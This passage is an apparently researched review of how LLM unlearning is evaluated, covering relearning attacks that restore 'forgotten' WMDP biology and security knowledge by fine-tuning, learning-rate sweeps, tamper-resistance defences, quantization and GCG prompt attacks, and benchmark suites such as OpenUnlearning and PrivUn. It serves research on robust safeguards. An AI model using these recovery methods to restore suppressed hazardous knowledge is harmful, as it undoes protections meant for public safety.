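A simpler experiment suggests why this works. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the male names until it never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off just after "Anthony". The model never saw "Mark" during this fine-tuning, but it began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again. With seven repetitions of the pair in the original data, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 fine-tuning steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. With three repetitions, it produced the pair in 23% of tests after 17 steps, and with one repetition it never did.

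Their explanation is that most unlearning methods lower the probability of each word in the forget set but leave the links between words in place. Once the model can produce the first word of a linked pair again, the link lets it produce the second.

Hu and colleagues also tested relearning on WMDP, using general public articles as the fine-tuning data. A language model graded the answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. In one version, the original model averaged 5.92, the model after gradient ascent 1.67 and the relearned model 5.20, so relearning recovered about 83% of the lost score. This is weaker evidence than the book-title results because the unlearned model often wrote garbled text, so some of the higher grade may reflect recovered fluency rather than recovered knowledge.

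The result also depended on how it was measured. After unlearning with RMU, the model's multiple-choice answers were easy to restore, but attempts to get it to complete sentences on the same subject failed. Knowing which layer RMU had altered made restoring the answers much easier.

### Facts that cannot help with one another

In October 2024, Deeb and Roger published a test much closer to the invented case. They built four sets of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, a filtered version of WMDP, and the birth years of made-up people. Some WMDP questions were near-duplicates and others followed the same template, so training on one could teach a model the answer to another. They removed these, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and security questions.

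They used 628 facts from each set for fine-tuning and 157 for scoring, then repeated the test with a different split. They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, a version of gradient ascent that also protects the retain set, and training on wrong answers. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning and scoring, because a removed fact should be missing in every format. They tried six learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and kept the best result from six passes through the data.

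For the three sets of facts the model had learned in its main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept accuracy on the retain set within 5% of the original. Even when RMU's strength on the event dates was increased until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, fine-tuning restored most of the forgotten dates.

For the made-up birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Those two may have recovered very little knowledge, since guessing alone would give a rate of about 25% if the original model knew nearly every birthday.

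Deeb and Roger could compare against a model that had never seen the facts only for the birthdays, because Llama had already seen the real facts. The highest accuracy that model reached on the birthdays was 31.2%, with a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. This is slightly above chance, as expected from the best of several runs. The RMU result on birthdays is therefore their clearest evidence of hidden knowledge. For the real facts, the evidence depends on how well they separated the training questions from the test questions, but a leak would have to be very large to explain recovery rates near 90%.

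An accidental flaw in the data can greatly change the result of a relearning test. In an early version of the birthday set, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and fine-tuning recovered the birthdays after unlearning. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods other than RMU.

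A relearning test also needs a case where the knowledge is certainly present, to show that the test can find it. Deeb and Roger built one by training only the first half of the network on the birthdays, until the model got 98% right. They then froze that half and trained the second half to hide certain people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays dropped to 35%, although the weights trained on them were unchanged. Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, but it missed about a quarter of it.

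They expect the test to miss more remaining knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because training on one fact would not help the model recover the others. The test also can't show whether a model has unlearned a skill such as programming, since no one can split a skill into independent facts.

### Whether topic or wording brings knowledge back

The tester must also choose the fine-tuning text. The 2025 benchmark BLUR sorted texts by how closely they matched the forgotten topic and found that closer texts brought back more of the forgotten knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found this comparison flawed because the sets of texts differed in size. The experimenters had trained for one pass through each set, so models trained on larger sets had received more updates.

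When Yoon and colleagues trained on each set for the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

They proposed that similar wording matters more than a shared topic. To measure the similarity of two sentences, they counted the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one into the other and divided by the length of the longer sentence:

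$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

They then directly compared two fine-tuning sets on TOFU. Each target question gave an author's place and date of birth, and the answer was the author's full name. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the target questions. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

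Fine-tuning on the same-wording set consistently restored more names than fine-tuning on the same-author set, even though only the same-author questions contain the missing names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-wording set restored names within a few updates, while the same-author set restored none however long the fine-tuning ran.

Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to the similar phrasing of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is". Only the name itself is secret, but unlearning suppressed the shared phrasing more than the names. Fine-tuning on other authors restored the phrasing, and the names came back with it. The 2024 name-list experiment fits this explanation. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it only 9% of the time, the same rate as gibberish.

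If they are right, unlearning should be harder to undo when the forget set has varied wording. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the target questions and repeated the unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps, fine-tuning brought back no names, and the model also kept more of its other knowledge. But they fine-tuned on the same set as before, whose similarity to the new forget questions was only 0.22. By their theory this was a weaker attack, and a tester who knew about the paraphrasing could vary the fine-tuning questions too.

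### Methods designed to resist relearning

By 2025, researchers were building unlearning methods specifically to survive fine-tuning. One approach uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing training technique, to look for weights where the model would still fail on the forget set after a small change in any direction:

$$\min_\theta \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \Big]$$

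Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the most damaging change of size $\rho$ or less, and $\lambda$ for the importance of the retain set. $L_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge. In the original experiments on WMDP and MUSE, SAM consistently made unlearning harder to reverse. But the guarantee only covers changes up to size $\rho$, and fine-tuning can move the weights further than that.

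Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested SAM again with a version of Deeb and Roger's protocol and got mixed results. They combined SAM with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to disfavour the forget set. The original model scored 57.6% on the WMDP security questions. After unlearning and relearning, it scored 57.1% without SAM and 57.7% with it, so SAM gave NPO no protection. SAM did help several other unlearning methods. One row of their results has the same five figures for the security questions and the event dates, so at least one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

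Their own method starts from an observation about which changes fine-tuning reverses. They used PCA to find the main directions in which the model's activations vary on the forget set. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, and relearning often reversed over 90% of those changes. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive how much of the change along direction $k$ comes back:

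$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ is a constant that grows with the learning rate. If a direction recovers 90% in a given number of steps, one with a tenth of the variance recovers only 21%. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the main directions before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into minor ones.

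Under the same formula, the low-variance direction would also reach 90% with ten times as many steps, which limits this approach. Xiao and colleagues argue that this won't happen in practice, because low-variance directions differ so much between texts that the updates along them cancel out.

The new method was tested on top of the strongest existing combination, which includes CIR, a filter that removes common directions from each weight update. In the main comparison on security questions, accuracy without the new method rose from 20.2% after unlearning to 37.2% after relearning, a recovery score of 17.0 points. With the new method, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 31.6%, or 5.7 points. But the models started from different levels, and the one at 20.2% was below chance, so it would gain about five points just by returning to chance.

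Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared versions of the two models with nearly the same accuracy after unlearning.

| Questions | Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Without minor components | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 |
| Security | With minor components | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 |
| Biology | Without minor components | 23.2% | 29.6% | 6.5 |
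| Biology | With minor components | 22.8% | 25.4% | 2.5 |

The advantage on security questions shrank from 11.3 to 6.6 points. On biology questions it was 4.0 points in both comparisons. The held-out test sets are small, with about 41 security and 29 biology questions, so a single biology question can move the score by up to 3.4 points.

SAM was also a stronger competitor than the main comparison table suggests, because Xiao and colleagues left it out. In their full results, SAM combined with CIR scored 28.5% on the security questions after relearning, compared with 31.6% for the new method, where lower is better. On biology, the new method did better, scoring 26.4% against 31.4% for SAM with CIR.

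Their relearning runs lasted up to 100 passes through the data, but the description of the protocol mentions no search over learning rates.

### What changed when testers varied the learning rate

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues show that this omission could matter a great deal in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026). They fine-tuned models from nine earlier unlearning and tamper-resistance methods at five learning rates and counted the steps until a model answered more than 60% of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

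The table gives averages over three runs for some of these models. "Not reached" means that accuracy was still below 60% after 510 steps, and the final accuracy is in brackets. TAR is a method designed to withstand tampering with the weights.

| Model | Accuracy at the start | Lowest rate | 5 times the lowest | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 10 |
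| RMU | 26% | Not reached (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | Not reached (51%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | Not reached (46%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Model trained on filtered data | 41% | – | – | Not reached (48%) | 126 |

At the lowest rate, seven of the nine methods stayed below 60% for the whole run. TAR gained less than two points, so a tester who tried only that rate would have concluded that it was almost immune. At eight times the lowest rate and above, all nine methods rose above 60% on average, mostly within 100 steps.

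This is strong evidence that none of the nine methods makes a model hard to retrain. It is weaker evidence about what the weights still contained, because the original model started at 48% and also needed fine-tuning to pass 60%, so part of the rise came from new learning or practice with the exam format. The unlearning did have some effect, since at the highest rate the unlearned models needed two to seven times as many steps as the original.

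Rosati and colleagues also proposed a defence that did survive the sweep. It multiplies a few of the largest components of selected weight matrices by a huge factor and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. But any training step large enough to be useful disrupts the weights so much that the model breaks down. With a large enough factor, every relearning run on Llama failed in this way.

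But this defence doesn't remove knowledge. Adding it left the model's WMDP score essentially unchanged, so relearning can fail because training is blocked, even though the knowledge is still there. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it, though the work required grows in proportion to the size of the model. They conclude that slowing training can prevent accidents but can't stop a capable attacker.

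Their sweep came three months before the minor-components method, so its result doesn't cover that method.

### A model that never learned the material

Deeb and Roger had already pointed out that, without a baseline, we can't tell whether a model that relearns material in 50 steps had hidden knowledge or just learned it quickly. A natural baseline is a model that never learned the material. For real subjects, this means training a model from scratch on data with the relevant texts filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues did this for *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), and one of their models is in the last row of the table.

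At the highest learning rate, the filtered model needed 126 steps to pass 60%, compared with 20 to 66 for the nine other methods. At a third of that rate, it was still at 48% after 510 steps, while the others passed 60% after 23 to 70 steps. This suggests that the nine methods left behind something that made the material quicker to learn.

The comparison is approximate because the filtered model has a different architecture and training history from Llama. Rosati and colleagues note that models of its kind barely respond to learning rates below about a third of the highest one. The gap at that rate may reflect the model more than the filtering, so the gap at the highest rate is safer to use.

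Before fine-tuning, the filtered model answered 41% of the biology questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The filter may have missed some texts, or general biology and hints in the wording may be enough to answer some questions. Either way, a model with little hazardous knowledge can score around 40%. Most of the unlearned models scored between 20% and 30%, which is lower than a lack of hazardous knowledge would explain. If fine-tuning raises such a model from 26% to 40%, it may only have restored the ability to make sensible guesses.

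This changes how recovery should be calculated. In the hypothetical example, a model never taught the material scores 25%, so a rise from 30% to 65% almost certainly comes from retained knowledge. On WMDP, the tester should also give the filtered model the same fine-tuning and compare final scores. An unlearning method has done as well as anyone could ask if its model takes as much time and compute to teach as the filtered one.

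### Stating the tester's budget

Even the filtered model passed 60% in the end, because anyone with enough data and computing power can teach a model a subject it never knew. No model with public weights can therefore be robust against unlimited fine-tuning. Let $B$ be the set of recovery attempts a tester is allowed to make, and $U(\theta)$ the unlearned model. The test then measures

$$R(B) = \max_{a \in B} \; \text{accuracy on held-out facts after applying } a \text{ to } U(\theta)$$

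Adding attempts to $B$ can raise this maximum but never lower it (apart from noise in the scores). A relearning result is therefore a lower bound on what someone else could recover, and a method can look more robust just because its inventors made fewer attempts.

In the studies above, results reversed or changed greatly depending on the learning rate, the choice of text, the length of fine-tuning, or whether the tester knew which layer had been altered. The control needs the same search over settings as the unlearned model, or the tester may mistake a lucky run for recovered knowledge. A relearning test with a proper search takes much more compute than an ordinary exam, which gives researchers a reason to try only one learning rate.

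A useful claim of robustness therefore includes the data used, the number of steps, the range of learning rates and the access the tester had. It also includes the accuracy on held-out facts for both the unlearned model and a control that never learned them. For the minor-components method, the evidence supports the claim that accuracy on held-out biology questions stayed near chance after up to 100 passes through the other four fifths of the forget set. It is not yet known whether accuracy would stay near chance at other learning rates, but a sweep like the one in February 2026 could test this.

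## Unlearning suites that include recovery, and checks on their scores

Relearning tests began as separate attacks by researchers who doubted a particular method. Since 2025, several groups have built recovery attempts into shared suites, so a method's developers can run them without designing their own attack.

Earlier tests mostly consisted of questions. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books and checked it with 300 questions, using GPT-4 to grade the answers. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) surveyed such evaluations in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found them limited and ad hoc, and tested the Harry Potter model more thoroughly. Its forgetting looked strongest on Eldan and Russinovich's measure. On trivia questions, the gap between it and the model before unlearning was smaller, and they consistently extracted more than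 a baseline amount of knowledge about the books.

Most evaluations still tested unlearning with questions alone. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from that year. In 82% of them, the evaluation compared results on questions about the forgotten material with results on questions about everything else. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. The WMDP paper had warned that its questions alone could give a false sense of safety, yet at least four papers used only those questions.

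Thaker and colleagues argue that such benchmarks overstate progress even without an attacker. They made small changes to the questions, keeping them coherent, on the same subject and in the same language. These changes were enough to expose information the model was supposed to have forgotten or to ruin answers it should have kept.

They trace this to two habits of benchmark design. One is keeping forget and retain questions strictly separate. A user might ask about a forgotten author and a remembered one in the same sentence, and methods tuned on separate questions failed badly once the two kinds of information were even loosely connected. The other is leaving the target vague. If the test questions are the only definition of what a model should forget, developers will fit their method to those questions.

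Hu and two other members of this team also wrote the 2024 relearning study with the invented book titles. Rewording a question is a much weaker test than fine-tuning, so there is little need to run a relearning test on a method that fails it. By January 2026, Lizzo and Heck had listed vulnerability to extraction alongside forgetting and general usefulness as things an evaluator has to check.

### What OpenUnlearning standardises

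In March 2025, a group led by Vineeth Dorna and Anmol Mekala released a shared code library for unlearning research. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) describes the problems the library was meant to fix. RMU's inventors had introduced it only for WMDP. NPO had one formula on TOFU and another on MUSE, so two papers reporting NPO scores might have tested different methods.

The library provides one interface for nine unlearning methods, 16 measures and the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks. Researchers can run a new method on every compatible benchmark and can use a measure from MUSE on TOFU. The maintainers of TOFU and MUSE now direct users to the library's versions of those benchmarks.

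It also includes three stress tests: relearning, probing and quantization. Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. Unlearning often changes weights so slightly that rounding cancels the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.418 and both values round to 0.4, the forgotten knowledge may come back without any new training.

### Testing the measures on models with known contents

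Dorna and colleagues then tested the measures on 60 versions of a small Llama model. They trained 30 on the target facts about TOFU's invented authors, presented as biographies, questions and answers, or paraphrases, and the other 30 on similar text without those facts. A measure is faithful if it gives higher scores to the models that have the knowledge. They report faithfulness as an AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

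Faithfulness is the easier requirement, because none of these 60 models was hiding anything. To test robustness, Dorna and colleagues started from about 400 unlearned models. For each measure, they discarded models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness and models that the measure itself still rated as knowing the facts. They then retrained the rest on the forget set. Any model would learn from this, so they compared the rise in score with that of a model trained without the forget set:

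$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise for the retrained model}}{\text{rise for the unlearned model}},\; 1\right)$$

If the score rises by 0.2 for the retrained model and 0.4 for the unlearned one, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model learned the facts twice as fast, so the measure had overstated how thoroughly they were removed.

For quantization, the score is

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{\text{score before}}{\text{score after}},\; 1\right)$$

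which falls when knowledge reappears after rounding. (The paper labels before and after the other way round, which would reward a measure for the opposite result, but its description makes the intention clear.) The overall score is a harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is itself the harmonic mean of $R$ and $Q$.

| Measure | What it looks at | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
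|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of an answer the model needs to complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | Share of the answer's tokens predicted exactly | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | Probability of right against wrong answers | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
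| Paraphrased ROUGE | Word overlap, with rewording | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ZLib | Whether the text was in the training data | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | Word overlap under a manipulative prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
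| MinK | Whether the text was in the training data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| LOSS | Whether the text was in the training data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| MinK++ | Whether the text was in the training data | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength and exact memorisation scored clearly higher than the other measures. The next nine scored between 0.66 and 0.73, and differences that small don't mean much. Truth ratio was the best at distinguishing informed models from uninformed ones, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness would have chosen it, but it was among the worst after relearning.

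The ranking is based on one model with about a billion weights and on facts that the model learned through fine-tuning. The ranking also leaves out probing, because the probed models scored so low on every measure that Dorna and colleagues could see no pattern.

Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, using a score that combines memorisation, privacy and usefulness. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, came first with 0.53, followed by RMU with 0.52 and UNDIAL with 0.42. The other five scored 0.15 or less. The score doesn't include relearning, although Dorna and colleagues had used relearning to test the measures. RMU's second place therefore doesn't conflict with the studies that recovered knowledge unlearned with RMU.

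The comparison handles excessive forgetting well. On the memorisation scale, where higher means less knowledge, the retrained model, which had never seen the facts, scored 0.31. GradDiff, a form of gradient ascent that also protects the retain set, scored 0.97, but its answers differed so much from the retrained model's that its privacy score fell to 0.003. SimNPO scored 0.32 on memorisation, almost the same as the retrained model. Dorna and colleagues caution that other ways of combining the scores give very different rankings.

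### Reaching a forgotten fact indirectly

A model may fail to name someone's country but still name the continent it is in. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, with six kinds of question that combine facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. Some chain two facts, such as by asking for the continent of a person's country of citizenship. Others use another name for the same thing, or require the model to apply a general rule, find what several conditions have in common, work by elimination, or reason backwards from a negative.

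GPT-4o wrote the questions and was instructed not to mention the forgotten fact. A separate language model broke each question back into simple ones to check that it depended on the intended facts, and another model checked that it had only one answer.

Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights. Their score for forgetting is

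$$\text{FQ} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Scores varied widely with the kind of question. On Llama, a method called task vectors, which subtracts the weight changes from training on the forget set, scored 63.5% on chained questions and 27.6% on backward reasoning. An attention-based method scored −54.8% on rule-based questions, so its accuracy there rose to about one and a half times its level before unlearning. Earlier benchmarks with indirect questions had mostly used chained ones.

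Some of the low scores may come from guessing. Suppose guessing is right 45% of the time and the original model gets 90% of questions right. A model that had lost the facts completely would still score only 50% on this scale. Questions about continents have few possible answers, and elimination narrows the choice further. A model that never knew the facts would be the right baseline, but the scale compares each model only with its original version.

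The benchmark tests recovery without fine-tuning, by sampling answers from the model instead of taking its top choice, emphasising important words in the prompt, or quantizing the weights. The recovery rate is the share of apparently forgotten questions that the model then answers correctly. On Llama, quantization alone recovered correct answers to 85.7% of the direct questions after gradient ascent.

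Indirect questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of 54 comparisons across all models, methods and attacks. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning blocks direct retrieval and leaves deeper connections intact. That may be right, but a question with few possible answers is also easier to guess correctly on a second try.

A suite needs several kinds of attack because one can recover answers that others do not. On the largest Qwen model, two of the three attacks recovered none of the answers to direct questions that the attention-based method had made the model forget, while the third recovered 90.8%. These rates cover fairly few questions, since the model had forgotten the answers to only 16.1% of the direct questions.

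Qian and colleagues found no method that combined forgetting, resistance to recovery and good reasoning. Their main example is PALU, which on Llama reached 93.0% forgetting with a largest recovery rate of 12.9%, but kept only half of the original reasoning score. The 93.0% is hard to reconcile with their detailed results for the same method and model, which show a score of 21.0% on direct questions.

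### PrivUn: private details and a retrained reference

Successful unlearning is easier to define for personal data, since a model either produces someone's e-mail address or it doesn't. In *PrivUn* (April 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues used the e-mails of Enron employees, which a US regulator had made public. They trained one copy of a Llama model with three billion weights on the e-mails and news articles, and a second copy on the news articles alone. The second copy serves as the retrained reference, which most unlearning studies lack.

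They tested 19 methods and variants at three levels: a direct question, a question with a few examples in the prompt, and a question after fine-tuning on 50 examples. The table gives the share of private details that each model revealed when the unlearning procedure had access to 20% of the details. For the unlearned models, the figures cover only that 20%. The last column shows how well each model answers questions about the news.

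| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | News answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never unlearned | 14.53% | 29.94% | 60.60% | 27.35 |
| Retrained without the e-mails | 0.02% | 4.95% | 13.14% | 26.69 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49% | 0.49% | 54.27% | 26.71 |
| NPO | 0.49% | 0.24% | 56.83% | 23.78 |
| DPO | 0.00% | 30.61% | 65.98% | 9.97 |
| RMU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 18.32% | 8.35 |

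The retrained model had never seen the e-mails but still produced 13.14% of the details after fine-tuning. Many work addresses follow a pattern based on a person's name, so 50 examples may be enough to learn it. RMU's 18.32% is only about 11% of the way from the retrained model's score to that of the model that never unlearned anything, so it is a less serious leak than it would look without the retrained model for comparison. Gradient ascent is about 87% of the way.

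The comparison isn't quite fair to RMU, because its fine-tuning ran for ten passes through the data, while the retrained model had only three. With equal training, the small gap between them might disappear.

But RMU's resistance came with a large drop in its score on news questions, from 27.35 to 8.35. Its score on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 52.59 to 50.45, so someone who checked usefulness with MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage.

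Chen, Wang and colleagues found that private details the unlearning procedure never saw were forgotten, and came back, at almost the same rates as the details it did see. After gradient ascent, 54.68% of the unseen details returned. A detail was more likely to fade if training on it would change the model's weights in a similar direction to the details used for unlearning (a correlation of 0.73), and who had written to whom had no effect.

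The same effect may have a simpler description. Every question asked for a named person's details in the same wording, so unlearning could have taught the model not to answer questions worded that way, for seen and unseen people alike. Yoon and colleagues found something similar on TOFU, where shared phrasing brought back names.

The study adds to the doubts about tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. One of them, Min-K, had an AUC of 0.436 on the original model and 0.424 after unlearning, both worse than random guessing, so it could not detect that unlearning had taken place.

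### Open-MMUnlearning: models that also read images

A model that takes images as well as text can reveal a fact through either. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, brought the OpenUnlearning approach to these models in October, with twelve unlearning methods and eight models. Their suite has four classes of robustness check:

- changing the model, through relearning or quantization;
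- looking for leftovers, with probes on its activations or text questions about something it learned from images;
- manipulating the input, through adversarial text or altered images;
- testing whether outsiders can tell that particular data was in the training set.

They compared ten methods on one benchmark of personal profiles, and averaged forgetting, usefulness and robustness into an overall score.

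| Model | Forgetting | Usefulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never unlearned | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Retrained without the profiles | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| Gradient difference | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 |

The first two rows show a problem with the overall score. A model that had unlearned nothing scored within 0.025 of the best methods and higher than three of the ten. Its forgetting score was only 0.009 below that of the retrained model, which had never seen the profiles. A method can gain far more by exceeding the retrained model's forgetting score than by matching it, and Dorna and colleagues had warned about this kind of excess.

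Chen, He and colleagues note that a plain average lets a method's strength in one area offset its weakness in another. With the harmonic mean that OpenUnlearning uses, MIP-Editor would stay first at 0.61, but gradient difference would fall from joint first to fifth. Chen, He and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its forgetting and usefulness scores on the same test data used for the reported results, so those scores are best cases.

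They also repeated the test of measures, using 13. BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases, came first with a score of 0.950, and a version of ROUGE came second with 0.921. ROUGE had come eighth out of twelve in OpenUnlearning. MinK++ came last in both studies. Extraction strength, which had come first in OpenUnlearning, was not among the 13. The ranking of measures therefore seems to depend on the data and the model, so it would be unwise to adopt one measure everywhere because it ranked first in a single study.

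### When the test supplies the answer

A recovery test can fail in the opposite direction if it adds knowledge to the model, which then looks like knowledge that survived unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checks two common kinds of test for this problem.

They first turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each invented author. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of these and tested it on the rest. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so its original training data could not have included the invented authors, yet its accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly. The questions must contain regularities that help a model pick the right option, and the resulting gain would count as recovered knowledge in a relearning test with the same questions.

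This is strong evidence against that set of questions, but it doesn't show that every relearning result has the same flaw. When Deeb and Roger ran the equivalent check on their made-up birthdays, a model without the facts stayed close to chance.

The other test was the modified GCG attack, which searches for a helpful string to put before each question. Łucki and colleagues had used strings of 100 tokens to bring an unlearned model to nearly 55% on WMDP biology. Feng and colleagues calculated that the answers it got right amount to about

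$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}$$

while a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

In principle, then, the string could contain the answers, but this is only an upper limit on what it could hold. Łucki and colleagues fitted their string to fewer than ten questions, which could hardly have supplied the answers to more than a thousand others.

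Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used seven questions to search for a helpful string on that model. Putting this string before the questions raised the score of the ordinary Llama model, which had not memorised them, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. The string may instead have helped the model use what it already knew, since seven questions contain little information about the others. Either way, the score rose in a model that had never unlearned anything, so a similar rise after unlearning doesn't prove that the unlearning failed.

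Their results on answer formats are more troubling for WMDP. A tester can read a multiple-choice answer from the letter the model gives the highest probability, or from the text it writes. With a string of this kind, an unlearned model scored 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Similarly, fine-tuning restored accuracy to about the original level when measured by letter, but not when measured by comparing the probabilities of the full answers, especially after NPO.

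The 26.3% score is close to chance on a four-option exam, but not when the model answers in its own words, because lucky guesses are rare in that format. The fair comparison is with the original model's score in the same format. Even so, much of the apparent recovery can be a restored ability to choose among A, B, C and D.

### When a model resists because it is broken

Gradient ascent had the best robustness score in Open-MMUnlearning and almost no usefulness left. An unlearned model that can't answer anything will also resist attempts to recover knowledge. A low recovery score can therefore have at least three causes:

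| What unlearning did | Forget-set accuracy afterwards | Recovery score | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | High | Near zero | Intact |
| Removed the knowledge | Low | Near zero | Intact |
| Broke the model | Low | Near zero | Poor |

Ataee and Triantafillou found the first and last of these in their own tests in September 2026. Their framework, TRIAGE, examines how unlearning has changed the model internally. For a set of texts $C$, it estimates how sensitive the model's loss $L$ is to each weight $\theta_i$:

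$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

It then measures how much these values shift during unlearning, on three kinds of text: the forget set, harmless text on the same subject, and general text. A well-aimed method should cause a large shift only on the forget set.

They applied one relearning procedure to 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned WMDP's biology and security material.

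| Outcome | Methods | Shift on general text | Accuracy recovered, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | Under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

RMU recovered 27.4 points and its adaptive variant 30.2. The collapsed models recovered at most 1.2, so ranking methods by low recovery would put them far ahead of RMU. The three methods in the first row would rank just as high, though they had unlearned nothing.

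Across all 11 models, those with a larger internal shift on the forget set tended to recover more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65). Part of this correlation probably arises because a model that has lost little accuracy has little to regain. DPO had lowered accuracy on the forget set by only 9.3%, compared with 48.4% for RMU. It would be better to compare the models by the share of lost accuracy they recovered.

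The collapsed models also did very badly on ordinary general questions, so a tester could notice the collapse without TRIAGE. The internal measure is more useful when it shows a change that accuracy doesn't. For example, DPO's shift was 17.8% on harmless biology and security text and 7.6% on the forget set, while its accuracy on related harmless questions fell by only 6.6%. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend further tests in these cases, because the shift could be harmless or the questions could be missing some damage. The measure also can't show whether knowledge is gone, since hiding it changes the model too.

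### What the remedies cost

The most useful addition to a suite is a reference model trained without the forget set and given the same recovery test, with the same number of training steps. Such a model is seldom available for facts learned in a large model's main training run, because training one is expensive and the original data is often unavailable. Suites such as TOFU and PrivUn avoid this problem by adding the knowledge through fine-tuning. But facts added this way may be easier to remove than facts from the main training run, so the reference is available mostly in cases where the result matters less.

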